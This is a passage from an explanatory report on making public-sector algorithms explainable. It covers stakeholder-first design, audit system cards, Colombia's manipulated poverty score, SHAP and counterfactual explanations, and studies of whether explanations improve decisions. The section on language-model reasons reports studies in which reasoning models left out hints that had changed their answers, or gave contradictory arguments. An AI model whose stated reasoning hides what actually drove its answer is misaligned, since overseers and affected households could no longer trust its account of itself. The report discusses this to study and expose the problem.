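Information needs also changed with the task. When end-users moved from a low-stakes question to one about health, the share who put a statement of the tool's limits among their three most useful features rose from 12 to 44 percent. Builders took more interest in matters such as audits and training data when choosing between AI models than when judging one answer. A housing department choosing a model is in much the same position and needs that information before it signs a contract.

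### Starting from the people who need to know

A design method called the stakeholder-first approach aims to stop engineers from choosing a technique and then looking for someone to show it to. It has four steps:

1. List the stakeholders, including those who never use the tool.
2. Decide what goal each has in wanting information. The method offers six: checking that the tool is valid, deciding how far to trust it, learning from it, seeking recourse against a result, checking fairness and protecting privacy.
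3. Turn the goal into a purpose, which is a specific question that the information should answer.
4. Choose a technique. This depends on whether the question is about the data, the algorithm or the output, and on whether it concerns one case or the whole system.

The method's worked example is a tool at Portugal's national employment agency. The tool predicts who is likely to be out of work for 12 months or more, using economic trends and personal details such as age, profession and time already unemployed. It rates each person as low, medium or high risk, and a job counsellor then decides what help to offer, such as retraining or job-search practice. The engineers gave counsellors a list of the factors that most raised or lowered each person's risk. They also gave officials an audit of the whole model for bias, but they designed nothing for the unemployed people.

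Suppose the tool rates a woman as low risk, but she expects to be out of work for a long time and wants more help. At the first step, she goes on the list of stakeholders. Her goal is recourse, and she wants to know why she was rated low risk and which entry in her record, if it were wrong, would change that rating. Because her question is about one output, the agency might send her a letter with her rating, the main factors behind it, the entries it was based on and an address for corrections.

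The method's designers, one of whom had worked on the Portuguese project, applied it to the project afterwards. The engineers had not used it. The case shows that the method can reveal a missing audience, but nobody knows whether such a letter would have helped. The engineers did have the counsellors in mind, and the explanations made the counsellors more confident, but their decisions became somewhat worse.

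The method's designers also put technologists in charge, because they think technologists know the available techniques and can apply them most cheaply. An engineer could complete all four steps without consulting anyone and misjudge what an unemployed person wants to know. The designers recommend interviews and joint design sessions with stakeholders, which would reduce that risk. But the steps begin after someone has decided to build the tool, and a stakeholder may want to know the reasons for that decision.

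### An audit drawn as a circle

The stakeholder-first approach leads to a different disclosure for each audience. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) instead proposes one standard summary of an audit, in which an auditor marks the tool against a fixed list of 56 criteria. These system cards are different from the documents of the same name that AI companies publish.

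The criteria form a four-by-four grid. The rows are the data, the model, the code and the whole system, including the people around it. The columns are the records of how developers built each part, the assessment of its qualities, the measures that reduce its faults, and the assurances about its use. One criterion for assessing the whole system is public awareness, which means that the public, and especially the people whose cases are at stake, must know that the tool exists, what it is for and how it works. They should also be able to find out how accurate and fair it is.

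The auditor marks each criterion as pass or fail, or on a scale such as poor to excellent. The results are drawn as four concentric rings, one for each column, and each ring is divided into quarters, one for each row. Each criterion is an arc coloured on a scale from red to green. A councillor comparing two housing models could see at a glance that one has red in the section for data.

The colours depend on how auditors mark each criterion, and Gursoy and Kakadiaris leave the detailed standards for this to later work. Until those standards exist, two careful auditors could colour the same tool differently. A card with 55 green arcs also looks reassuring even if the one red arc is for human oversight. That criterion covers whether officials have suitable rules and mechanisms for overruling the tool. A city could earn a green arc for this even if its caseworkers had overruled the model only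 three times all year, so it would need to publish that number beside the card. Nor can a household use the card to learn about its own score.

### Privacy, trade secrets and overload

Disclosure can harm the people it should help. Suppose the city publishes every household's score and four features but leaves out the names. A neighbour who knows that one family has six children and a disabled grandmother could find that family's row and learn how often its members went to hospital. The city can avoid this by showing each audience different data. The auditor sees every row, each household sees its own, and the public sees totals for groups large enough to hide any one family. Even an audit can intrude on privacy, because testing a model for ethnic bias may require data on ethnicity that the city would not otherwise process.

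Secrecy claims arise mostly when a public body buys its tool. Murray-Rust and colleagues report that companies and officials often cite commercial sensitivity as a reason not to disclose. This claim is weak for most of the seven objects. A vendor may own the code, but the purpose, the cut-off and the record of overrides belong to the city. The claim is stronger for the model itself, but the city can make the auditor's access to it a condition of the contract. The city has much less bargaining power after it has paid.

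Too much detail about a model can also make users less able to notice and correct its errors, according to experimental work cited by Murray-Rust and colleagues. A short notice with the full documents behind it would suit most readers, provided that the notice includes unflattering facts such as error rates. If a city puts a tool's purpose on the first page and its error rates on page 300, it has disclosed both, but few people will find the error rates.

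### Colombia's poverty score

Officials' best argument for secrecy is the risk of gaming, in which people change the facts, or the record of them, to get a better result. Colombia has had this problem with Sisbén, a score the state uses to decide who qualifies for social programmes.

Its first version ran from 1994 to 2003. Interviewers asked households about their housing, utilities, education and family, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. An urban family scoring 47 or less could get subsidised public health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and software, but municipalities conducted the interviews and processed the answers.

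*Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) covers the records of about 18 million people in urban areas. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the eligibility formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people had scores just within the limit of 47 than just above it, and the gap widened over the following years. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them had a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people, in a country of roughly 40 million, had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003.

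A recession in 1999 might have made more families poor, but it would not have stopped them from scoring 48. The researchers also applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody could gain a benefit by lying, and found no jump at 47. The effect of releasing the formula is harder to separate from that of another change at about the same time. Families were learning that they needed a low score, not just an interview, to get insurance, which gave mayors who wanted votes more reason to lower scores. The release made cheating much easier, but it may not account for the whole rise.

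Most of this evidence suggests that officials altered the data, rather than poor families who had read the rules. The government had given the formula to people who could change the data and whose superiors stood to gain if they did. The jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were close. It was smaller where there were more community organisations and newspaper readers, though these correlations were weak. Politicians had also used the system before they knew the formula, by holding more interviews around elections.

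The formula also helped to expose the cheating. Camacho and Conover used it to recalculate people's scores from their recorded answers. The results mostly matched the recorded scores, so in most places the false information was already in the answers and nobody had typed over the final score. An outsider with only the scores could have seen the jump but could not have worked out where the false information was entered.

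Colombia responded by introducing a second version in 2003, with a new questionnaire and a secret formula. Individuals still manipulated the new version, as documented in a 2008 study that Camacho and Conover cite. The formula is still confidential, according to the Colombian digital rights foundation Karisma (2025). Nineteen social programmes have used the score, each with its own cut-off, according to *Technology and Human Rights* from CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University.

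The state has also tried to verify people's answers, and Karisma reports that a 2016 redesign set up exchanges with 34 public and private databases to do so. In principle, such checks could let a government publish its formula and still catch false claims. But they also mean the state looks into more of people's lives, and Karisma objects that this stigmatises poor people as frauds. According to Karisma, Colombia's Constitutional Court has also found that the system's rules do not reliably capture the vulnerability of some social groups. A family in one of those groups could answer truthfully and still lose out, and it would struggle to prove why without seeing the formula.

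### When to publish anyway

The case for publishing is strongest when outsiders can check the inputs and when the rule might be wrong, as the averaging rule behind the Australian welfare debts was. In the invented city, a caseworker can check the number of children and the hospital visits against records. The number of months without a home depends much more on what the household says and the caseworker writes down. The city could publish all four features and spend its checking budget on the months without a home.

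Suppose publication leads 12 households to find mistakes that had wrongly kept them below the cut-off, and lets five others obtain a home with a false entry. Each false entry takes a home from a household that should have had one, so the net gain is seven correctly placed homes. If one dishonest supervisor could alter entries for 50 households, wrong placements would outnumber the corrections. The city will not know these numbers in advance, but it could check a random sample of files before publication and another a year later.

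The city could also publish only some of the information. For example, it could give the public the features and last year's cut-off, and share the exact weights only with the auditor and a few independent researchers. Households could still check the relevant facts in their files, but they could not calculate how much a correction would change their score. The city's system is already somewhat harder to game than Colombia's, because its cut-off depends on how many homes there are and who else applies, so nobody knows in advance that 72 will be enough.

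Secrecy is easier to justify when a tool selects people for inspection, since a landlord who knows which signs prompt a visit can hide them. Even then, the city could publish the tool's purpose, its error rates and how often inspectors ignore it, because none of this would help anyone evade a visit.

Keeping the weights secret is least effective against insiders, who have the most opportunity to cheat. A supervisor who sees hundreds of files and their scores can work out roughly which answers matter, while a household sees one file at most. The city needs other protections against insiders, such as a log of every changed entry and regular checks for scores that cluster just above the cut-off.

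## How explanations are produced, and whether they are accurate

Publishing a model's weights helps a household only if somebody can use them to work out the household's score. The city can either use a model simple enough to follow, so that the calculation is the explanation, or use an opaque model and apply a second method afterwards to explain the scores.

### A model that fits on one page

Suppose the invented city's four-feature model is a table of points.

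| Fact about the household | Points | Household that scored 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | 20 | 20 |
| Months without a home (up to 8) | 4 each | 3 months: 12 |
| Emergency hospital visits in the past year (up to 2) | 8 each | None on file: 0 |
| Children (up to 4) | 5 each | 4 children: 20 |
| Anyone with a disability | 12 | Yes: 12 |
| Total | 100 at most | 64 |

A caseworker can check this sum by hand. The hospital visit missing from the file is worth 8 points, which would raise the household's score from 64 to the cut-off of 72.

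An algorithm can use data to choose the items in a scoring table and the points for each. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Four of its five yes-or-no items add a point each, and the fifth, being 40 or older at release, subtracts one. The predicted risk ranges from 11.9 percent for a total of −1 to 95.3 percent for a total of 4.

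Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should rest on models like this one, and that explaining opaque models is the wrong goal. If an explanation matched an opaque model's calculation in every case, it could replace the model. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and those people have no way to tell that they are affected.

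Rudin also points to mistakes in data entry. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, about 73 percent of files with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 4 percent of files with four entries. An opaque score is also hard to combine with other information. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and she thinks many judges may not know that.

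Her third argument is that simple models are often just as accurate. In data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS did. But matching COMPAS does not show that three rules can match the best available model. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin's work on failures in New York's electrical grid is better evidence. The algorithms her team tried performed within 1 percent of each other on a fixed set of data, but being able to read the models helped the team correct the data and significantly improve its predictions.

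### What simplicity can cost

On some tasks, interpretable models are less accurate than opaque ones. Babic and Cohen share Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanations, but they acknowledge this trade-off and want institutions to do so openly.

The loss is likely to be greatest where features matter in combination. A points table is additive, so each feature contributes the same amount whatever the others are. If a long spell without a home is much more harmful for people who are also often in hospital, the table will miss that extra harm. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse on data dominated by such combinations.

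The performance gap between simple and complex models varies widely across datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several models on a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1. On one dataset, logistic regression, a weighted sum much like a points table, scored 0.701, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost scored 0.974. But a single decision tree, which people can also follow if it is small, scored 0.932 on that second dataset, so most of the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost there came from choosing the wrong simple model.

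Linear models do poorly in broad rankings. They came near the bottom of *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for data in tables. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) reports a newer TabArena ranking of 37 methods on 51 datasets. The best linear entry had an average rank of about 31, while the leading neural network averaged about 4. These averages reflect how regularly linear models do worse than other methods, but they don't measure the size of the difference in performance.

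In public policy, a complex model may be only slightly more accurate than a simple one. Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2024), in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, predicted which Danish students would finish their degrees. They measured how often a model ranks a student who finishes above one who does not, so guessing would score 50 percent. Average school grades and the choice of programme gave 64.6 percent. Logistic regression on more detailed grades gave 68.5, and a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, gave 69.6. Most of the improvement over average grades and programme choice was therefore already achieved by logistic regression. The extra point from the transformer could still matter to a country that ranks all its applicants this way, but it would be a small gain for a model that nobody can follow.

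*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) also studied public policy problems and found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. But it did not find interpretable models any easier to explain, which is a problem for Rudin's position. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) describes nominally interpretable additive models with pairs of features whose curves are so irregular that a practitioner can't check them against what is known about the subject. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that additive models using only a few features can miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly. The city's table might treat young people leaving foster care unfairly in this way if their risk depends on something other than its four features.

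The city would have to test several models on its own records. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a household will still be homeless in a year, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics gave little guidance on which to choose. Rudin suggests requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurately interpretable models do the same job. A city could include this requirement in its invitation to bidders.

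### Dividing a score among the features

Some housing tools have no scoring table to consult. The county algorithm in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023) takes an applicant's records from a data warehouse, predicts events such as emergency-room visits, and produces a score from 1 to 10. Feature attribution, the usual way to explain such a model, assigns part of the score to each feature.

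A widely used attribution method, SHAP, borrows a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit for feature *i*, and *n* is the number of features. The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in the set. v(S) is the model's score when the features in *S* have the household's own values and all the others have baseline values. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The formula calculates how much the score changes, on average, when feature *i* is added, across every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

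Suppose the city's opaque model gives a score of 10 to a baseline household that has just lost its home and has had no hospital visits. Changing only the time without a home to eight months raises the score to 30. Changing only the number of hospital visits to two raises it to 20, and making both changes raises it to 60.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
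| B first, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

SHAP therefore assigns 30 points to A and 20 to B, which together account for the 50 points between the baseline and the household's score. If the features did not interact, the household would score 40. The interaction adds another 20 points, which the formula splits equally between A and B.

These credits are easy to misread. Without its hospital visits, the family would have scored 30, not the 40 it might infer from being told "your hospital visits added 20 points". The credits also depend on the baseline. If the city compared the family with a newly homeless household that had also been to hospital twice, the baseline would be 20, A would get 40 points and B would get none. Both explanations are correct, but each is relative to a different baseline.

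The number of scores required grows from four with two features to more than a million with 20. One version of the method, KernelSHAP, therefore estimates the credits from a sample, and another, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of decision trees. LIME, an alternative method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a weighted sum to the results, using the weights as the explanation.

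### The smallest change that alters the result

Counterfactual explanations are usually produced by searching for the smallest change that would have altered the result. For the household with 64 points, either one more hospital visit or two more months without a home would have been enough.

Nobody should take either change as advice, and some changes are impossible. *Explainable machine learning for public policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2023) contrasts reducing a debt, which a person may manage, with becoming ten years younger. Some methods search only for changes a person could make, but on a list that ranks people by hardship, the only way to move up may be to become worse off.

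The same explanation can help people check a file. It would show the mother whose March hospital visit is missing which entry she needs to correct.

Rudin objects that the "smallest" change differs from person to person. Two months in a shelter and one night in hospital have no common unit, so whoever writes the software decides which is smaller, and therefore which explanation the household receives. The software could show several changes, but a long list would be harder to use.

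A counterfactual about a score may also reveal little about the outcome. The Los Angeles survey has 34 questions, most of them answered yes or no. According to *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), the city's policy recommended short-term help for people who scored 7 or less, either short-term help or permanent supportive housing for scores from 8 to 11, and supportive housing for 12 or more. One different answer could move someone from 7 to 8. But the city never had enough places to follow this policy as written, and *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* reports that it later used the score to determine eligibility rather than priority. A person told that one more point would have changed their recommendation might still have waited years for housing with that point.

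Explanations can also use examples. The software might show a caseworker a few past households that resemble the current one, with their scores and outcomes, or the past records that most influenced the model. Caseworkers already think in terms of similar cases, so they may find examples easier to use than a list of credits. The usefulness of the examples depends on how the software measures similarity, and the city would have to remove details that identify other families.

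### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the output, and plausible if it seems reasonable to its reader. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as in the case of the family whose missing clinic records were not revealed by a reassuring explanation.

An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still misrepresent how the model produces them. In the data Rudin has used, age and criminal history correlate with race. A simple model could therefore use race to reproduce many of the results of a risk tool that uses only age and criminal history. An auditor would want to know about this pattern, but telling a defendant "you scored high because you are Black" would misstate how the tool calculated the score.

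An implausible explanation can be the most valuable kind if it is faithful. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Explanations showed that it rated patients with asthma as low risk, which no doctor would believe. Those patients did die less often, but only because hospitals routinely gave them more intensive care, and the model had no information about that care. A method designed to produce plausible explanations might have hidden the problem.

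The usual way to check faithfulness is to change the input. If an explanation identifies hospital visits as the main factor, removing them should lower the score considerably. But different attribution methods often identify different factors.

### Methods that disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 21 had seen methods disagree in their explanations of the same prediction. One interviewee had two explanations of a loan refusal, and a bankruptcy counted in favour of refusal in one but against it in the other.

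The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four datasets. In one test, a neural network used seven features to classify 4,937 defendants as high or low risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on data with more features, and at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. When 25 researchers and practitioners had to choose between conflicting explanations, in 86 percent of their answers they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way of deciding.

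*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that we should expect some of this disagreement because the methods often compute different quantities. This is why the two baselines in the housing example gave different credits. On this view, a method is unstable only if its results change when its settings stay the same. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a household that receives one list of reasons does not know that another setting would have produced a different list.

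*XALIGN* (2026) treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a reason to look more closely before acting. This is a sensible first check, but agreement between two versions of SHAP is weak evidence because both estimate the same quantity and will share its faults.

Explanations can also change when the method stays the same but the model differs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8 percent of these pairs, at least one of the three most important features differed. Running the method again on an unchanged model gave identical results, so random error was not the cause. A fairness audit might find a person's sex among the top three reasons in one model but not in another, even though both made the same prediction.

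Retraining can have a similar effect. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable SHAP rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. The problem arises when features carry nearly the same information. For example, months without a home and nights in a shelter might overlap so closely that one training run relies more on the first and the next run more on the second. Caraker and colleagues proved that with such features no ranking can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. They propose averaging over at least 25 models and reporting ties. The city could then tell a household that its long period without a home mattered, without saying which of the two records counted more.

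Even the way an office records a number can change an explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept a model fixed and sorted people's ages into bands. Depending on the bands, between 45 and 94 percent of cases had a large change in their SHAP credits with no change in the predicted result. The overall ranking of features barely moved. A council could therefore rely on the ranking to learn what matters in general, but an explanation of one household's score is more likely to depend on how ages were banded.

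### What an attribution cannot show

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a limit on complete and linear attribution methods that applies even when the methods work exactly as designed. A method is complete if its credits always add up to the difference between the score and the baseline. It is linear if, whenever features do not interact, it credits each one as though it stood alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes on the way from the baseline to the case.

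Suppose an official wants to know whether another month without a home would raise or lower a household's score. She sees only the SHAP credit and may use any rule to draw a conclusion from it. Her rule has one guaranteed success rate for models whose scores would rise and another for models whose scores would fall. By the theorem, these two rates add up to at most 100 percent, which she could also achieve by tossing a coin.

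This happens because the credit compares the household with a distant baseline, while the official is asking about a small change. For example, a model might score a household 10 when it is newly homeless, 60 after six months, and 55 after seven, because many families have found other help by then. The six months get a credit of +50, yet one more month would lower the score. Another model could give the same credit but raise the score in the seventh month, so the official cannot tell from the credit alone which way the score would move.

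The theorem applies only when the feature varies continuously, or at least takes more than a few values, and the baseline includes values outside the range the official is asking about. The model must also come from a family flexible enough to bend in this way, such as neural networks of moderate complexity. For linear models, such as a points table without caps, attributions give the right answer. The theorem shows that the credits alone, without further knowledge of the model or the data, can't guarantee a right answer, though SHAP may still be right about a particular model. It doesn't cover simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the case.

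Since a worst case might never occur in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used explanation methods to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, LIME and the model's slope at the case being explained sometimes did much better, but nobody could have predicted when.

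Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly instead. The official can re-enter the household's file with seven months instead of six and read the new score. Checking many features over a range of values takes more runs. In one of their calculations, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect a model's sensitivity to any of ten features more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms, provided its output could not change too sharply. A computer can do that quickly for a housing model, but the city needs permission to run the vendor's model as often as it likes.

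### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can produce an explanation in ordinary words without any of these methods. If a user asks why a household should wait, the answer may read like a caseworker's note: the family has been homeless for only three months and has had no hospital visits. But the model generates these reasons as it generates all its text, by predicting what should come next, and nothing in that process ensures that they describe what led to the recommendation.

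Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text can influence the answer, so it is better evidence of how the model reached it than a reason added afterwards, but it can still leave out factors that affected the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint, so length and detail are poor signs that the reasoning is accurate.

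In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare two things, without giving hints, and then reversed the question. For example, they asked whether place A is further south than place B, and then whether B is further south than A. Some models consistently answered yes to both or no to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate of these contradictions was 13 percent for GPT-4o mini, a small model, and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

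The two experiments measured different things, so Claude's results don't contradict each other. Chen and colleagues counted only cases in which a hint had changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues looked for one particular kind of inconsistency across ordinary questions. Together, the results suggest that a capable model may seldom contradict itself and still fail to mention an outside influence. The first experiment is probably closer to the risk a housing department faces. An old note in a file calling a family "difficult" could affect the model's answer, while the reason it gives mentions only months and hospital visits. Newer models have since replaced those used in both experiments, so the percentages may no longer hold, but a department can repeat the test by deleting the note and running the file again.

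A citation is easier to verify than a generated reason because the official can check it without trusting the model's account of itself. If an eligibility assistant states that a family qualifies for a deposit loan under section 12 of the city's housing rules, the official can confirm that section 12 exists, read what it requires and compare that with the family's file.

The check can confirm that the rule supports the answer, but not that the rule produced it. If the assistant finds a helpful section for some families and overlooks it for others, every citation may be correct while the overall pattern is unfair. An auditor would have to compare the answers for similar families to detect this. For an official deciding one case, though, a rule that applies is usually a sufficient reason for the decision.

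When a decision depends on a number, it is safer for a separate program to calculate the number and the language model to describe it. The school district's tool already works this way, so a planner can compare the language model's sentence with the optimiser's figure. The housing department could do the same with its points table. The language model would write the letter, and ordinary software would reject any letter whose figures did not match the table.

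### What policy users need from these methods

Amarasinghe and colleagues, who have worked on more than 100 projects with governments and non-profit organisations, distinguish five uses for explanations in public policy. Each use involves a different question, as the housing list shows.

| Use | Who needs the explanation | Question about the housing list |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in the model | Developers | Does the score use information that the city would not have in time? |
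| Deciding whether to adopt it | Head of housing | Do the main factors make sense for the whole list? |
| Deciding whether to act on a score | Caseworker | Is this score wrong? |
| Deciding how to act | Caseworker | What kind of help does this household need? |
| Seeking a different result | Household | What is wrong in the file, or what could change? |

They then looked for evidence that existing methods serve these uses. A type of method could earn the top rating only if at least one example had improved results in a well-designed study with a real task, real data and the people who normally do the work. No type earned it for any of the five uses. Most studies had tested explanations on standard datasets or on people recruited online, often by asking them to guess a model's output. The few that came closer had other faults. One gave anaesthetists predictions and explanations together, so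 nobody could tell whether the explanations had contributed anything.

In 2023, a city buying an explanation tool could not have pointed to a convincing trial on a task like its own, though the lack of good studies is not evidence that the methods fail.

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute part of the problem to researchers who design methods for a general goal, such as transparency, without a particular user in mind. Policy data add to the difficulty. A model may count a person's jail bookings over the past six months, one year and five years. Overlapping features like these make SHAP rankings unstable. They also make a short points table harder to build, because somebody has to choose a few features from hundreds.

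Attributions fall short most clearly when a caseworker has to decide how to act. An attribution might show that hospital visits raised a household's score by 20 points, but that figure would be the same whether the family needed a ground-floor flat, a visiting nurse or help with a medical bill.

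## Whether explanations improve decisions

The instrumental argument for explanations is that a caseworker will decide better if she can see why a tool produced its output. Researchers can test this by giving explanations to only some people and comparing both groups' decisions with the correct answers. In 2023, Amarasinghe and colleagues looked for such tests in public policy and found no convincing ones. Other researchers have since pooled dozens of laboratory experiments and published several trials in public services.

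### Trusting a tool and relying on it well

Appropriate reliance means following a tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it. As Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it.

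Suppose a caseworker in the invented city decides whether each of 100 files is missing a record. A tool proposes an answer for each file and gets 80 right. Only two answers are possible, so whenever she overrides a wrong answer, she gets the right one. The table shows her results before and after the city adds an explanation to each proposal.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
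| Right proposals she follows, out of 80 | 95 percent: 76 | 98 percent: 78.4 |
| Wrong proposals she follows, out of 20 | 70 percent: 14 | 95 percent: 19 |
| Wrong proposals she overrides | 6 | 1 |
| Correct decisions | 76 + 6 = 82 | 78.4 + 1 = 79.4 |

Without explanations, she scores 82, slightly better than the tool alone. With them, she trusts the tool more and follows it in about 97 files instead of 90. Her score falls to about 79, which is lower than if she had copied the tool every time.

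The general rule is

share correct = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

where *p* is how often the tool is right, *a* is the share of right proposals she follows and *b* is the share of wrong ones she follows. When *p* is 80 percent, a one-point rise in *a* gains four times as much as a one-point rise in *b* loses. Here *a* rose by 3 points and *b* by 25, so she lost more than she gained. If the tool had been right 95 percent of the time, the same two changes would have raised her score by 1.6 points. An explanation that simply makes people more compliant can therefore help with a very accurate tool and do harm with a mediocre one.

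Higher trust can also go with less checking. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI support, people who trusted the system more used its explanations more and the underlying evidence less. The correlations were weak and do not show which came first, but they are a reason not to judge an explanation by how much people trust the tool afterwards.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that tried to improve appropriate reliance, using explanations and other methods, and measured it by what people did. Seven reported an improvement, five reported a decline and six found no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so they provide little evidence about officials with years of experience.

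### Small gains in the laboratory

A meta-analysis of explainable AI (XAI), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), combined the results of 33 studies in which people sorted cases into categories and every decision was either right or wrong. Some studies compared explained AI advice with no advice, and others compared it with the same kind of advice without an explanation.

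Haag reports that AI advice with an explanation raised performance by 0.52 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's scores vary) compared with no support, in data from about 4,600 people. That would lift an average performer above roughly 70 percent of people working unaided. Adding an explanation to AI advice raised performance by only 0.09 standard deviations compared with the advice alone, in data from about 7,700 people. That would lift an average performer above roughly 54 percent of people given only the advice. Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice rather than the explanation.

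Even 0.09 may be too high. In the 17 studies that Haag rated at low risk of bias, the gain from explanations was 0.05, which could be due to chance. In the four rated at high risk, it was 0.28. The estimated gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences were not statistically significant.

These studies may miss some effects of explanations in an office, where a caseworker often knows things about a family that the tool does not. People recruited online to classify strangers probably have no such knowledge. Haag also measured only whether decisions were correct, and left out studies that gave explanations after the task to help people learn.

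An earlier and broader meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covered 370 results from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers. It found that explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference to performance. It also found no overall synergy, which would require a person and an AI system together to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. People with AI support did 0.64 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

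The relative skill of the person and the system did make a difference. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at noticing when the advice is wrong. If so, an explanation would help officials least on the tasks where they most need the tool, because they would lack the knowledge to judge the explanation.

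### Learning when the tool is wrong

People might use explanations better if they got feedback on which of their decisions were correct. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten of the papers included any conditions with feedback.

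Synergy was clearly negative, at −0.31, when people had explanations but no feedback, and was estimated at 0.30 when they had both. The second estimate rests on only 24 results, and its plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. Berger and colleagues are more confident that, among people given explanations, synergy was higher with feedback than without it. But this finding compares different studies, since none of the 74 assigned feedback at random. The studies with feedback may have had other advantages, although the pattern held when the researchers adjusted for the factors in the original meta-analysis.

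*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from explanations, even though all participants learned the right answer after each case. In the experiment, 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, which was right roughly 70 percent of the time. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also read a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

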